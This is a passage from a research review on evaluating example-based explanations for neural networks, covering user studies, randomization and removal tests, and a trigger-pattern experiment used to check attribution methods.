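Liu and colleagues' main results concern decision accuracy. Participants saw a test image with one example from each class and chose the image's class without seeing the network's prediction. Some participants saw the nearest example from each class. Others saw the nearest example from the predicted class and the farthest one from the other class, which steers people towards the network's answer. Liu and colleagues call this persuasive support and advise against using it in practice. A control group saw a random example from each class. The table gives the share of correct answers.

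| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Random from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest from each class, ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest from each class, combined network | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive, ordinary classifier | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Persuasive, combined network | 97.8% | 90.0% |

The butterfly figures come from 30 people in each condition, and the X-ray figures from about 250 people in total, none of them recruited for having medical training. Participants' accuracy on pneumonia was 15.3 points higher with the combined network than with the ordinary classifier's neighbours, and 13.2 points higher than with random examples. On the butterflies, the ordinary classifier's neighbours were worse than random examples.

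These gains are far larger than expected from the slight preferences in the head-to-head comparisons. This may be partly because the reported comparisons with real people left out the example from the other class. Under the ordinary classifier, replacing the nearest example from the other class with the farthest one raised accuracy on butterflies by 19 points, with the example from the predicted class unchanged. People therefore seem to rely heavily on the contrast between the two images. The subclass test scores only one of them, so a metric could do well on it without helping people decide.

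Participants would also have done better on the X-rays by copying the network, which was right about 97% of the time. Liu and colleagues withheld its predictions so that people would decide for themselves. Their experiment therefore shows which examples help people who have to decide alone, but not whether people who see both a prediction and an example are more accurate than the prediction itself.

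Seeing a photograph's nearest neighbours can also make people worse at classifying it themselves. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) showed 149 people photographs and asked whether each was about baseball and whether a classifier would say so. One group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours in the last two of three rounds. The researchers deliberately chose photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class. The group shown neighbours labelled 98.9% of the photographs correctly before the neighbours appeared and about 93% afterwards, while the control group stayed at about 98%. For one photograph, 99% of the control group gave the right answer, compared with 56% of those who saw the neighbours.

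The same study has the best human evidence for the identical class test. People who saw neighbours predicted the classifier's output better when more of the neighbours had the class the classifier chose, and did worse than the control group when few did. In the last round they averaged 14.3 correct predictions out of 20, compared with 12.8 for the control group. But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in every round, so a participant could score 14 just by labelling each photograph correctly and assuming that the classifier would agree.

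### Persuasion and justification

Liu and colleagues warn against leaving the classifier unchanged and searching for examples with a separate network trained only on human judgements of similarity, though this would be the simplest way to show people examples that look right to them. They say the explanation then "becomes persuasion rather than justification", because the viewer would take the resemblance as a reason for the prediction when the classifier had no part in finding it.

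Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "moth" because of the tree bark in the background. To explain the label, a separate network finds a training photograph of a moth with the same wing pattern. The resemblance is real and the label is correct, but a viewer will conclude that the classifier relied on the wings and will expect it to recognise the same moth on a white wall.

Liu and colleagues' method avoids the most obvious version of this problem because one network both classifies the image and finds the neighbours. But the layer used to find neighbours can still encode a resemblance that doesn't affect the prediction. In the experiment with fictional insects, triplets whose candidates shared a class were enough to make the neighbours look right. Those triplets carry no information about which class an image belongs to, so training on them doesn't teach the network to use the resemblance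 when it classifies. A moth could then appear as a neighbour because of its wing pattern even though the network still bases the label on the bark.

### How convincing people find a past case

The first study of whether cases convince people, *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, 2003), used a familiar subject, whether someone leaving a pub is over the legal driving limit. Its case-based system predicted blood alcohol. According to Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, 37 people rated how convincing the predictions were when accompanied by a past case, a rule, or no explanation. Cases scored significantly better than rules.

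Hanawa and colleagues cite this study as a reason to explain by similar examples. But it compared cases with rules, not good cases with bad ones, so it doesn't support one relevance metric over another. The domain also suits cases unusually well, because most adults have some idea of how drinks, food and time affect a person and can judge for themselves whether the comparison is fair.

Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, returned to the same domain and did vary the similarity. They chose 12 test cases from 85 recorded pub visits, some with a very similar nearest neighbour and some without. About half of the system's predictions were wrong, and the 89 participants weren't told which. After each prediction, participants rated on five-point scales how convincing the explanation was, whether it gave good information for assessing the system's decision, and whether they would trust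 the system in future.

Similarity had a significant effect on conviction and trust, but not on how informative people found the explanation. Less similar cases probably got lower ratings, though Gates and colleagues say they can't establish this definitively. The prediction was the neighbour's outcome, so the most similar case always had the predicted class. The effect on conviction is therefore some evidence that conviction varies even among examples that pass the class test, as the argument for a stricter test requires.

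Gates and colleagues also tried adding the nearest case with the opposite outcome. They expected it to help people judge how far the comparison held, but it lowered conviction by about 0.3 points compared with the nearest neighbour alone, and trust by a similar amount. They treat this as a disadvantage, but half of the predictions were wrong, so some loss of conviction may have been justified. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an example from each class helped people reach the right answer when the examples came from a suitable network, so a less convincing display can still be more useful.

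Gates and colleagues report that a later evaluation by Doyle's group tested cases chosen nearer the decision boundary in three domains. People favoured them for bronchiolitis but not for blood alcohol or the other medical domain, so the preference doesn't seem to be general.

### Trust and the forgiveness of errors

Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, studied examples as explanations for a neural network instead of a case-based system. In three experiments, 184 participants saw the network's right and wrong classifications, with or without training examples as explanations. The error rate ranged from 3% to 60%. Participants rated how correct and reasonable each classification was, how much they trusted the system as a whole, and how satisfied they were with it.

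The examples affected only how people judged the network's errors, which seemed less wrong to those who saw an explanation. Trust depended more on how often the network failed. In related experiments by the same group, trust fell once the error rate went above about 4%.

Kenny and colleagues' findings complicate the argument from algorithm aversion that bad examples would make accurate predictions look like mistakes. They found something close to the reverse, that ordinary nearest neighbours make mistakes look acceptable. If a network reads a "6" as a "0" and the explanation shows a "0" that looks somewhat like this "6", the viewer may decide that the error was understandable. That is sometimes true and useful to know, but it's a problem if the viewer is supposed to catch errors.

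*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that example-based explanations often made people more likely to follow an AI's predictions, including incorrect ones, without making their final decisions more accurate. Whether people follow a system's predictions is also a better measure of trust than a questionnaire, since people can say they trust a system and then ignore it. For this reason, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measures what people do when it tests counterfactual explanations.

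Examples still compare well with heat maps of the important pixels, the main alternative for images. When Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked people to judge whether a network had labelled a photograph correctly, heat maps helped no more than nearest training examples did. Nguyen's group later found that people were less likely to accept wrong predictions when shown neighbours from several of the most probable classes instead of only the predicted one. Such a display would fail the top-k class test by design, because its examples come from several classes.

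### What subclass matching could improve

Subclass matching should improve perceived similarity more reliably than any other outcome. The improvement will be small where people can't see the difference between subclasses, as with viral and bacterial pneumonia, or where another subclass looks nearly the same, as with crabs and lobsters.

Conviction should improve too if the effect of similarity that Gates and colleagues found for pub visits also holds for photographs, though how much is unknown. Most subclass scores come from randomly merged classes, where mismatches look more absurd than in natural classes, so even a study that confirmed the effect on conviction with merged classes wouldn't settle the question for natural classes.

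There is less reason to expect an effect on trust. Gates and colleagues found that similarity affected how people rated their future trust after each prediction, but Kenny and colleagues found that examples made no difference to trust in the system as a whole. One bad example may briefly lower someone's confidence without changing their view of a system they have watched for longer.

A metric that finds close look-alikes could raise or lower decision accuracy, because it finds them for wrong predictions too. Suppose a network labels a ringlet butterfly "moth". Grad-Cos, or any other metric that favours the predicted class, will then select the moth most like this butterfly, and the closer the resemblance, the more believable the mistake. Hanawa and colleagues' test leaves out wrong predictions, so it can't detect this effect. The harm is small if the network is nearly always right, but a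 metric with a higher subclass score might leave people worse off if their job is to catch the network's errors.

### The case against case-based explanation

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues that designers should generally avoid explaining predictions by citing similar cases unless the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier or something like it. The first reason is that people seem to dislike such explanations. Binns and colleagues compared four styles of written explanation for automated decisions such as loans and insurance prices, and Dodge's group did the same for predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend. In both studies, people rated the case-based style worst. One participant objected that the system had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. Dodge also cites van der Waa and colleagues, who found that examples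 persuaded people to follow wrong advice.

Dodge also argues that two cases far from a decision boundary can differ a great deal and still get the same prediction, while a tiny difference close to the boundary can change it. A viewer who sees only that the cases are similar can't tell whether they are near the boundary. Missing information makes this worse. Two drivers may match on age, mileage and speeding but differ in how much they drink, which the insurer's data may not include.

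The most serious objection is that a similar case is at best weak evidence for a prediction, and sometimes evidence against it. In the study by Dodge's group, the explanation counted against the prediction for 16% of the test data, because fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted label. Dodge adds the practical objection that the training data may be private or no longer available.

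The complaint that people dislike example-based explanations is the easiest to answer. It comes from studies of fairness, where people may partly resent having a person's future judged by what others did. That objection doesn't apply when a program compares one cat with another. When Cunningham and colleagues and Gates and colleagues asked how convincing the explanations were instead, cases did well. But both studies used case-based systems, which are the exception Dodge allows. Their results show that people can like this form of explanation, but not whether it suits a neural network.

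Self-refuting explanations are easy to prevent by showing only examples with the predicted class. But if most of the identical cases have the other label, the user ought to know, and this restriction hides that. A metric scores better on the identical class test if it follows the restriction.

*Comparables XAI* gives a better answer to the argument about distance. It borrows a technique from estate agents, who start from a comparable house and adjust its price for each difference. If the comparable house has 500 square feet less living space and each square foot is worth $70, they add $35,000. The method makes these adjustments one attribute at a time, following the AI model's predictions from the comparable house to the one in question. The user can see which differences change the model's prediction, and by how much. In the paper's user study, people made more accurate estimates with these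 adjustments than with unadjusted examples or simple linear adjustments. This works for a table of attributes, but it's much harder to see what the steps between a frog and a cat would be.

Perhaps the best reply to Dodge is to claim less for the examples. A similar case is weak evidence that a prediction is right, but it can still help someone who is weighing the evidence themselves. Liu and colleagues' participants diagnosed pneumonia more accurately with well-chosen neighbours from both classes than with random ones, and nobody asked them to accept a conclusion because of one resemblance. The drawback of this reply is that the examples no longer explain a prediction, since the participants never saw one.

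## Whether plausible examples are the ones that mattered to the model

A photograph of a cat, shown to explain a network's label for a second cat photograph, may have mattered to the prediction in two ways. The network may represent the two photographs similarly, or training on the first may have contributed to the label. Viewers can't tell either from the photographs. Researchers test for a shared representation by changing the network, and for an effect of training by changing the training set. The results can conflict, even for a single metric, and a score on the subclass test doesn't show whether the example mattered in either way.

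### Replacing the trained network with an untrained one

Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced the model randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) to check heat maps, and Hanawa and colleagues adapted it to training examples. They use a relevance metric to rank the whole training set by relevance to a test input, first with a trained network and then with a randomly initialised one. The Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. A metric passes if the correlation is near zero, because a metric that gives the same order for an untrained network can't be reflecting what the trained one learned.

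The table gives the average correlations for four of the networks.

| Metric | MNIST, CNN | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | AG News, Bi-LSTM | Segment, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw inputs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Grad-Dot | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Grad-Cos | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

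Metrics on raw inputs don't use the network, so their correlation is always 1.00. On MNIST, squared distance and the dot product over all hidden layers have correlations of 0.79 and 0.80, similar to cosine. The correlations for the five gradient metrics are within 0.08 of zero on every model.

All-layer cosine has an almost perfect subclass score on the MNIST network, yet it ranks the training images in nearly the same order before training as after. So a metric can do well on subclasses while depending little on what the model learned, as the success of raw pixels on the same digits suggested.

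Hanawa and colleagues fail the all-layer metrics on the randomization test because some of their correlations exceed 0.7. But they pass squared distance and cosine on the last hidden layer, whose correlations reach 0.62 and 0.60 on Segment, far outside the range of ±0.088 that they give for unrelated rankings. They also pass or fail each metric as a whole, although the correlations vary widely between networks. All-layer cosine has a correlation of only 0.02 on MobileNetV2, the network on which it beats Grad-Cos most clearly on the subclass test. (The randomization test used a version trained on the original ten labels, so the two results come from slightly different networks.) For a network like this one, the randomization test gives no reason to prefer Grad-Cos.

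A high correlation doesn't always mean the metric is flawed. Untrained layers tend to keep similar inputs close together. If training preserves most of that arrangement, a metric that compares the trained activations accurately will still produce a high correlation and fail.

Passing the test proves even less. A metric that ranked the training images at random for each network would get a correlation of about zero, the ideal result. Another metric could list every training image of the predicted class first, then all the rest, and sort both groups by pixel similarity. It would depend on the network only through the predicted label. If the untrained network's labels are unrelated to the trained network's, and pixel similarity is unrelated to class, the average correlation would be about 0.67 for ten equally sized classes and 0.39 for four. A metric can therefore get a moderately low correlation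 even if it uses only the network's predicted label.

### Deleting the examples and retraining

Removal tests measure whether the top-ranked training examples affected a model's prediction. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, train an image classifier on all the training data and pick 100 test images that it classifies correctly. For each image, an attribution method ranks the training examples. The researchers delete a set number from the top of the list and train a network from scratch on the rest. If this network misclassifies the image, the deleted examples count as having mattered. The score is the share of the 100 predictions that flip, measured for increasingly large deletions.

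Their own method scores a set of examples by how much less certain the prediction would become without them. For a single example, this score is close to RelatIF but ignores whether the example helped or harmed the prediction. On CIFAR-10, one version or another of the method flipped the most predictions at every deletion size. TRAK, which approximates influence functions using compressed gradients, was close behind. On a language task with pairs of sentences, an ordinary influence function did best for small deletions. Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer was never the strongest of the older methods.

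These tests delete sets of examples because deleting a single one usually changes very little. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, trained thousands of models on handwritten digits, each with one of 5,000 training images left out, and compared the actual changes in output with those each method predicted. Every method beat chance for logistic regression, but none worked well for a small neural network. A removal test is therefore only indirect evidence about an explanation that displays one photograph, since the photograph may belong to a set that mattered to the model but have had little effect by itself.

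Tailor and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the cause of the prediction. They added a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, 50 from each class, and gave those images the label of the next class, so that cats became "deer". The network learned to misclassify almost any test image with the pattern. For a test cat with the pattern, a good method should retrieve the 50 altered training cats. The table shows the share of these cats that each method placed in its top 50.

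| Method | Altered images found |
|---|---|
| Information loss (Tailor and colleagues) | 100% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 98.5% |
| Influence function | 5.8% |
| Grad-Dot | 1.0% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |
| Random ranking | 1.1% |

Here the simplest similarity metric found the examples that had caused the network's errors, while the methods meant to estimate influence mostly missed them. The metric probably works because the network responds strongly to the pattern, so images that share it lie close together in the last layer.

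The retrieved explanation is just what a developer needs to see, but it would look absurd. A viewer would see a cat labelled "deer" explained by another cat labelled "deer", and might not notice the pattern in the corner. The example passes the identical class test, and the subclass test excludes the case because the prediction is wrong.

### Predicting the outputs of many retrained networks

The linear datamodeling score is a broader check. Researchers draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, all the same size, and train a network on each. For a test input $x$, they record the output $f_j(x)$ of the network trained on $S_j$. Then they add up the scores $\tau(x, i)$ that the attribution method gave to the examples in that subset,

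$$g_j(x) = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau(x, i),$$

and compute the Spearman rank correlation between the outputs and the sums:

$$\text{LDS}(x) = \rho\big(\{f_j(x)\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \{g_j(x)\}_{j=1}^{m}\big).$$

Suppose three subsets have sums of 5, 3 and 1, and the networks trained on them give the class "animal" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The method correctly predicts which subset gives the highest probability but swaps the other two, so its score is 0.5. Researchers average this score over many test inputs.

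Deng and colleagues used 50 networks, each trained on a random half of the data. Grad-Cos did better than chance on logistic regression and on a small network for handwritten digits. On a larger image classifier, a music generator and a text generator, only TRAK got a non-negligible score, and only when it combined several independently trained networks. Grad-Cos matches classes almost perfectly, but that evidently doesn't make it good at predicting the effects of training data.

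This is weaker evidence against Grad-Cos than it looks. With 5,000 training images, each sum has 2,500 terms, and the displayed example is at most one of them. A metric could pick an excellent example for every input and still score poorly because of the values it assigns to the other 4,999 images. The gradient lengths that Grad-Cos discards also matter for predicting outputs, but they mostly make it harder to choose a good image to display.

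### The same methods scored both ways

*DualXDA*, by Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, gives the most direct comparison of subclass matching with retraining, because it scores the same methods on both. Changing the sparsity setting of the paper's own method, DualDA, changes the attributions but not the classifier, so it shows whether the two scores rise and fall together.

Besides the linear datamodeling score, they used two retraining measures. Both rank training examples by their average relevance across the test set, ignoring sign. The first retrains a network on only the top-ranked examples, and a good method should keep the network accurate. The second retrains without the top-ranked examples, and a good method should lower accuracy as much as possible. The table shows what happened when DualDA spread its relevance over more examples.

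| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass test | Better | Little change | Better |
| Linear datamodeling score | Worse | Better | Better |
| Retraining on the top examples | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Retraining without the top examples | Better | Better | Worse |

A better subclass score went with better results on some retraining measures and worse results on others, and the pattern differed between datasets. Because the retraining measures conflict, this table doesn't show whether better subclass matching goes with higher or lower faithfulness.

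A network retrained on the top tenth of the MNIST images reached 41% accuracy at the setting that spreads relevance most widely and 98% at the most concentrated setting. An accuracy of 41% on such an easy task suggests that the selected tenth contained few or no images of several digits. If so, the measure partly reflected how evenly the method picks from the classes, which has little to do with whether any one explanation is faithful.

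The ranking of methods can also change with the test. In the earlier DualView comparison, gradient cosine easily beat the influence function on the CIFAR-10 subclass test. But when Yolcu and colleagues retrained the same type of network on the tenth of CIFAR-10 images each method ranked highest, accuracy was 69% with the influence function's images and 27% with gradient cosine's. On AwA2, the influence function's images gave only 16%, well below several other methods, so its advantage isn't dependable.

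Grad-Cos may score much lower on the class test if a designer heavily compresses the gradients of a large network. Yolcu and colleagues reduced every gradient to 128 random projections, which adds an error of around 0.09 to each cosine. They report that most methods scored below 0.2 on the class test on AwA2, and they don't list Grad-Cos among the exceptions, although its score was near-perfect in Hanawa and colleagues' experiments.

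### How a preference for the predicted class distorts the results

Methods that pass the class test have an unfair advantage in removal tests. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If a method ranks only cats at the top for a test cat, deleting its first 1,000 choices cuts the share of cats in the training set from 10% to about 8%. The retrained network will be slightly less likely to predict "cat" for any ambiguous photograph, whichever cats the method picked. A method that picks 500 cats and 500 dogs deletes fewer cats and also removes examples of a rival class, which makes the network more likely to predict "cat". The cats-only method will therefore flip more predictions even if it chose the cats at random.

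Tailor and colleagues deal with this by letting every method choose only from training examples with the test input's label. They cite Hanawa and colleagues to explain that some methods favour that class. The restriction gives every method a perfect score on the class test, so any remaining difference must come from which members of the class it picks. The subclass test measures something close to this. The restriction also hides differences between methods, because a method gets no credit for finding the right class or for finding an example from another class that affected the prediction. Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may have amplified the effect of deleting the examples their own method chose. The natural baseline for a deletion test is to delete random examples from the same class, since that will also flip some predictions.

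Another of their experiments shows how much class balance can matter. They retrained a network on the 1% of CIFAR-10 images that each method ranked as most useful for a set of 500 test images. A random 1% gave 30.8% accuracy, while TRAK's selection gave 15.7% and the influence function's gave 23.2%. The older methods all improved substantially when they had to pick equally from every class, so much of their poor performance came from an uneven mix of classes rather than poor choices of individual images.

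The restriction to one class comes from Singla and colleagues (2023). *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* reports that ranking same-class images by their closeness in a separate feature space is a strong baseline for attribution. This ranking uses nothing from the classifier under study except its label, so randomizing the classifier would leave the order within the class unchanged. The method would therefore do badly on the randomization test but well when researchers delete the images it selects, which is awkward for anyone who wants one standard of faithfulness.

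These results are consistent with each other. Two networks trained on the same photographs probably depend on many of the same ones, so a method can predict which images matter without using either network. An outside text-embedding model had similar success matching safety labels in the tests on fine-tuned language models. Singla's baseline is also the best evidence that plausible examples often are ones that mattered, because deleting a group of images that resemble the input and come from the right class affects the prediction. But the baseline gives the user no information about the particular network that labelled the cat, since it would produce the same explanation whether the network relied on the wallpaper or the whiskers.

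Merged classes would allow a cleaner test of the subclass question. Suppose class A contains cats and ships. A researcher could train one network without 500 of the cats and another without 500 of the ships, then compare how many test cats each misclassifies. Both deletions shrink class A by the same amount, so the preference for the predicted class would not affect the comparison. If deleting cats caused far more errors, that would be some evidence that subclass matching is faithful in the causal sense. If the results were similar, a metric that returned a cat would make the explanation more plausible but no more faithful.

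### Letting the neighbours make the prediction

A designer can avoid much of this by making the displayed examples produce the prediction. Su, Li and Lease do this with ordinary language models in *Wrapper Boxes* (2023). They fine-tune a model on a classification task, run every training text through it, and store the activations that feed its final layer. Then they replace the final layer with an older, transparent method that classifies new texts from these activations. The simplest version takes a vote among the nearest training texts. Another uses a decision tree to predict the most common label among the training texts that reach the same leaf. A third uses only two or three clusters and gives each new text the label of the nearest one.

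Switching to nearest neighbours changed accuracy by less than 1% for each of three language models on both tasks (detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another). Other measures changed more. With one model, the share of toxic statements that the system caught fell by a statistically significant 5.6%.

Su and colleagues specify that the neighbours faithfully explain the wrapper's prediction, which might differ from the original network's. The system replaces the classifier, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

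Complete faithfulness also requires showing every example that took part in the vote. A system that consults many examples but displays only a few gives a simpler explanation that omits part of the reason for the prediction. Consulting only a few lets the system show them all, but may make it less accurate. When the neighbours disagree, a faithful display includes those with the losing label, which fail the top-k class test. Su and colleagues suggest choosing the neighbours in a shortened display so that most of them agree with the prediction, which is friendlier to users but represents the vote less faithfully.

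Even in this system, the displayed neighbours are rarely decisive. Su and colleagues searched for a set of training texts whose removal would change each prediction. With nearest neighbours they always found one, but on the toxic-speech task its median size was 211, out of about 6,900 training texts, because when the closest neighbours are removed, others with the same label take their place. The search also kept the stored activations fixed, although the removed texts had helped to shape them during fine-tuning, so the neighbours fully explain the vote but only partly explain how training led to it.

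Nor does the wrapper make an odd neighbour look any more plausible, and Su and colleagues haven't tested their explanations on users.

### Consistency and sufficiency

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures that need no retraining. Consistency is the chance that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction. Sufficiency is the chance that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same prediction, whether or not the system would have displayed that explanation for it.

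For explanations by example, consistency is nearly the same as the identical class test. A system might show one particular frog, labelled "animal", for many inputs. If the metric always passes the identical class test, all those inputs must have the prediction "animal", so consistency is perfect. Consistency would also be perfect if the system showed the same frog for every input it predicted to be "animal".

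Sufficiency is more demanding, but testing it requires deciding when an example "applies" to an input. The frog could, for instance, apply to every input at least as similar to it as the cat is. With cosine similarity in a hidden layer, this is a real test, because some lorries might be that close to the frog. With Grad-Cos, the test can be trivial. In the linear two-class model with non-negative inputs, a positive score requires the predicted label to match the frog's, so any example with a positive score is sufficient by construction. These measures show how well an explanation predicts the model's output, but not whether the example had any part in producing it.

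### Should anyone measure plausibility?

Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) that plausibility shouldn't be an evaluation goal at all. If designers select explanations for being convincing, they will also get convincing explanations of wrong predictions, and the user loses the chance to notice the error. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about the judge and the defendant rests on the same worry, as does Liu and colleagues' complaint that an explanation can become persuasion.

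*From Plausible to Actionable* describes recent evidence that people were often persuaded by the explanations language models wrote for their own wrong answers, and may have become worse at spotting errors as a result. The effect may well be weaker for training examples, because a photograph is harder to tailor to an answer than a written explanation.

The same paper criticises evaluations that compare an explanation with a single reference answer. Two people who read the same post may disagree about whether it is hate speech, and each may have good reasons. A doctor may reject an explanation that a layperson finds impressive. The paper recommends accepting several valid explanations and taking the audience's expertise into account. The subclass test does neither, because it has one right answer per input, which is the same for every audience.

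Hanawa and colleagues respond to the same variation among users by requiring one narrow match for everyone, while the position paper would accept any match that some reasonable group of users finds sensible. The narrow match is safer for a product with an unknown audience. For a known audience, such as radiologists, asking them which differences matter makes more sense.

They answer the broader objection by saying that the tests are minimal requirements, which only screen out explanations that nobody could use and don't reward persuasion. This is convincing for the worst metrics. If a metric returns the same strange photograph for thousands of unrelated inputs, the photograph tells a user almost nothing about any of them, and a designer can reject the metric without a theory of what people find convincing.

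"Nobody" is too strong, however. Representer points did badly on the subclass test in the DualView comparison but found the planted mark every time. A developer looking for the cause of an error would want them. The reply is also weaker when researchers use the tests to rank metrics, as Hanawa and colleagues do.

The reply also doesn't address wrong predictions, for which a metric passes the class test by showing an example that supports the mistake. Researchers know the true labels of their test inputs, so they could apply the class test only to correct predictions, as they already do with the subclass test, and separately measure whether the examples shown for wrong predictions help people notice the mistake.
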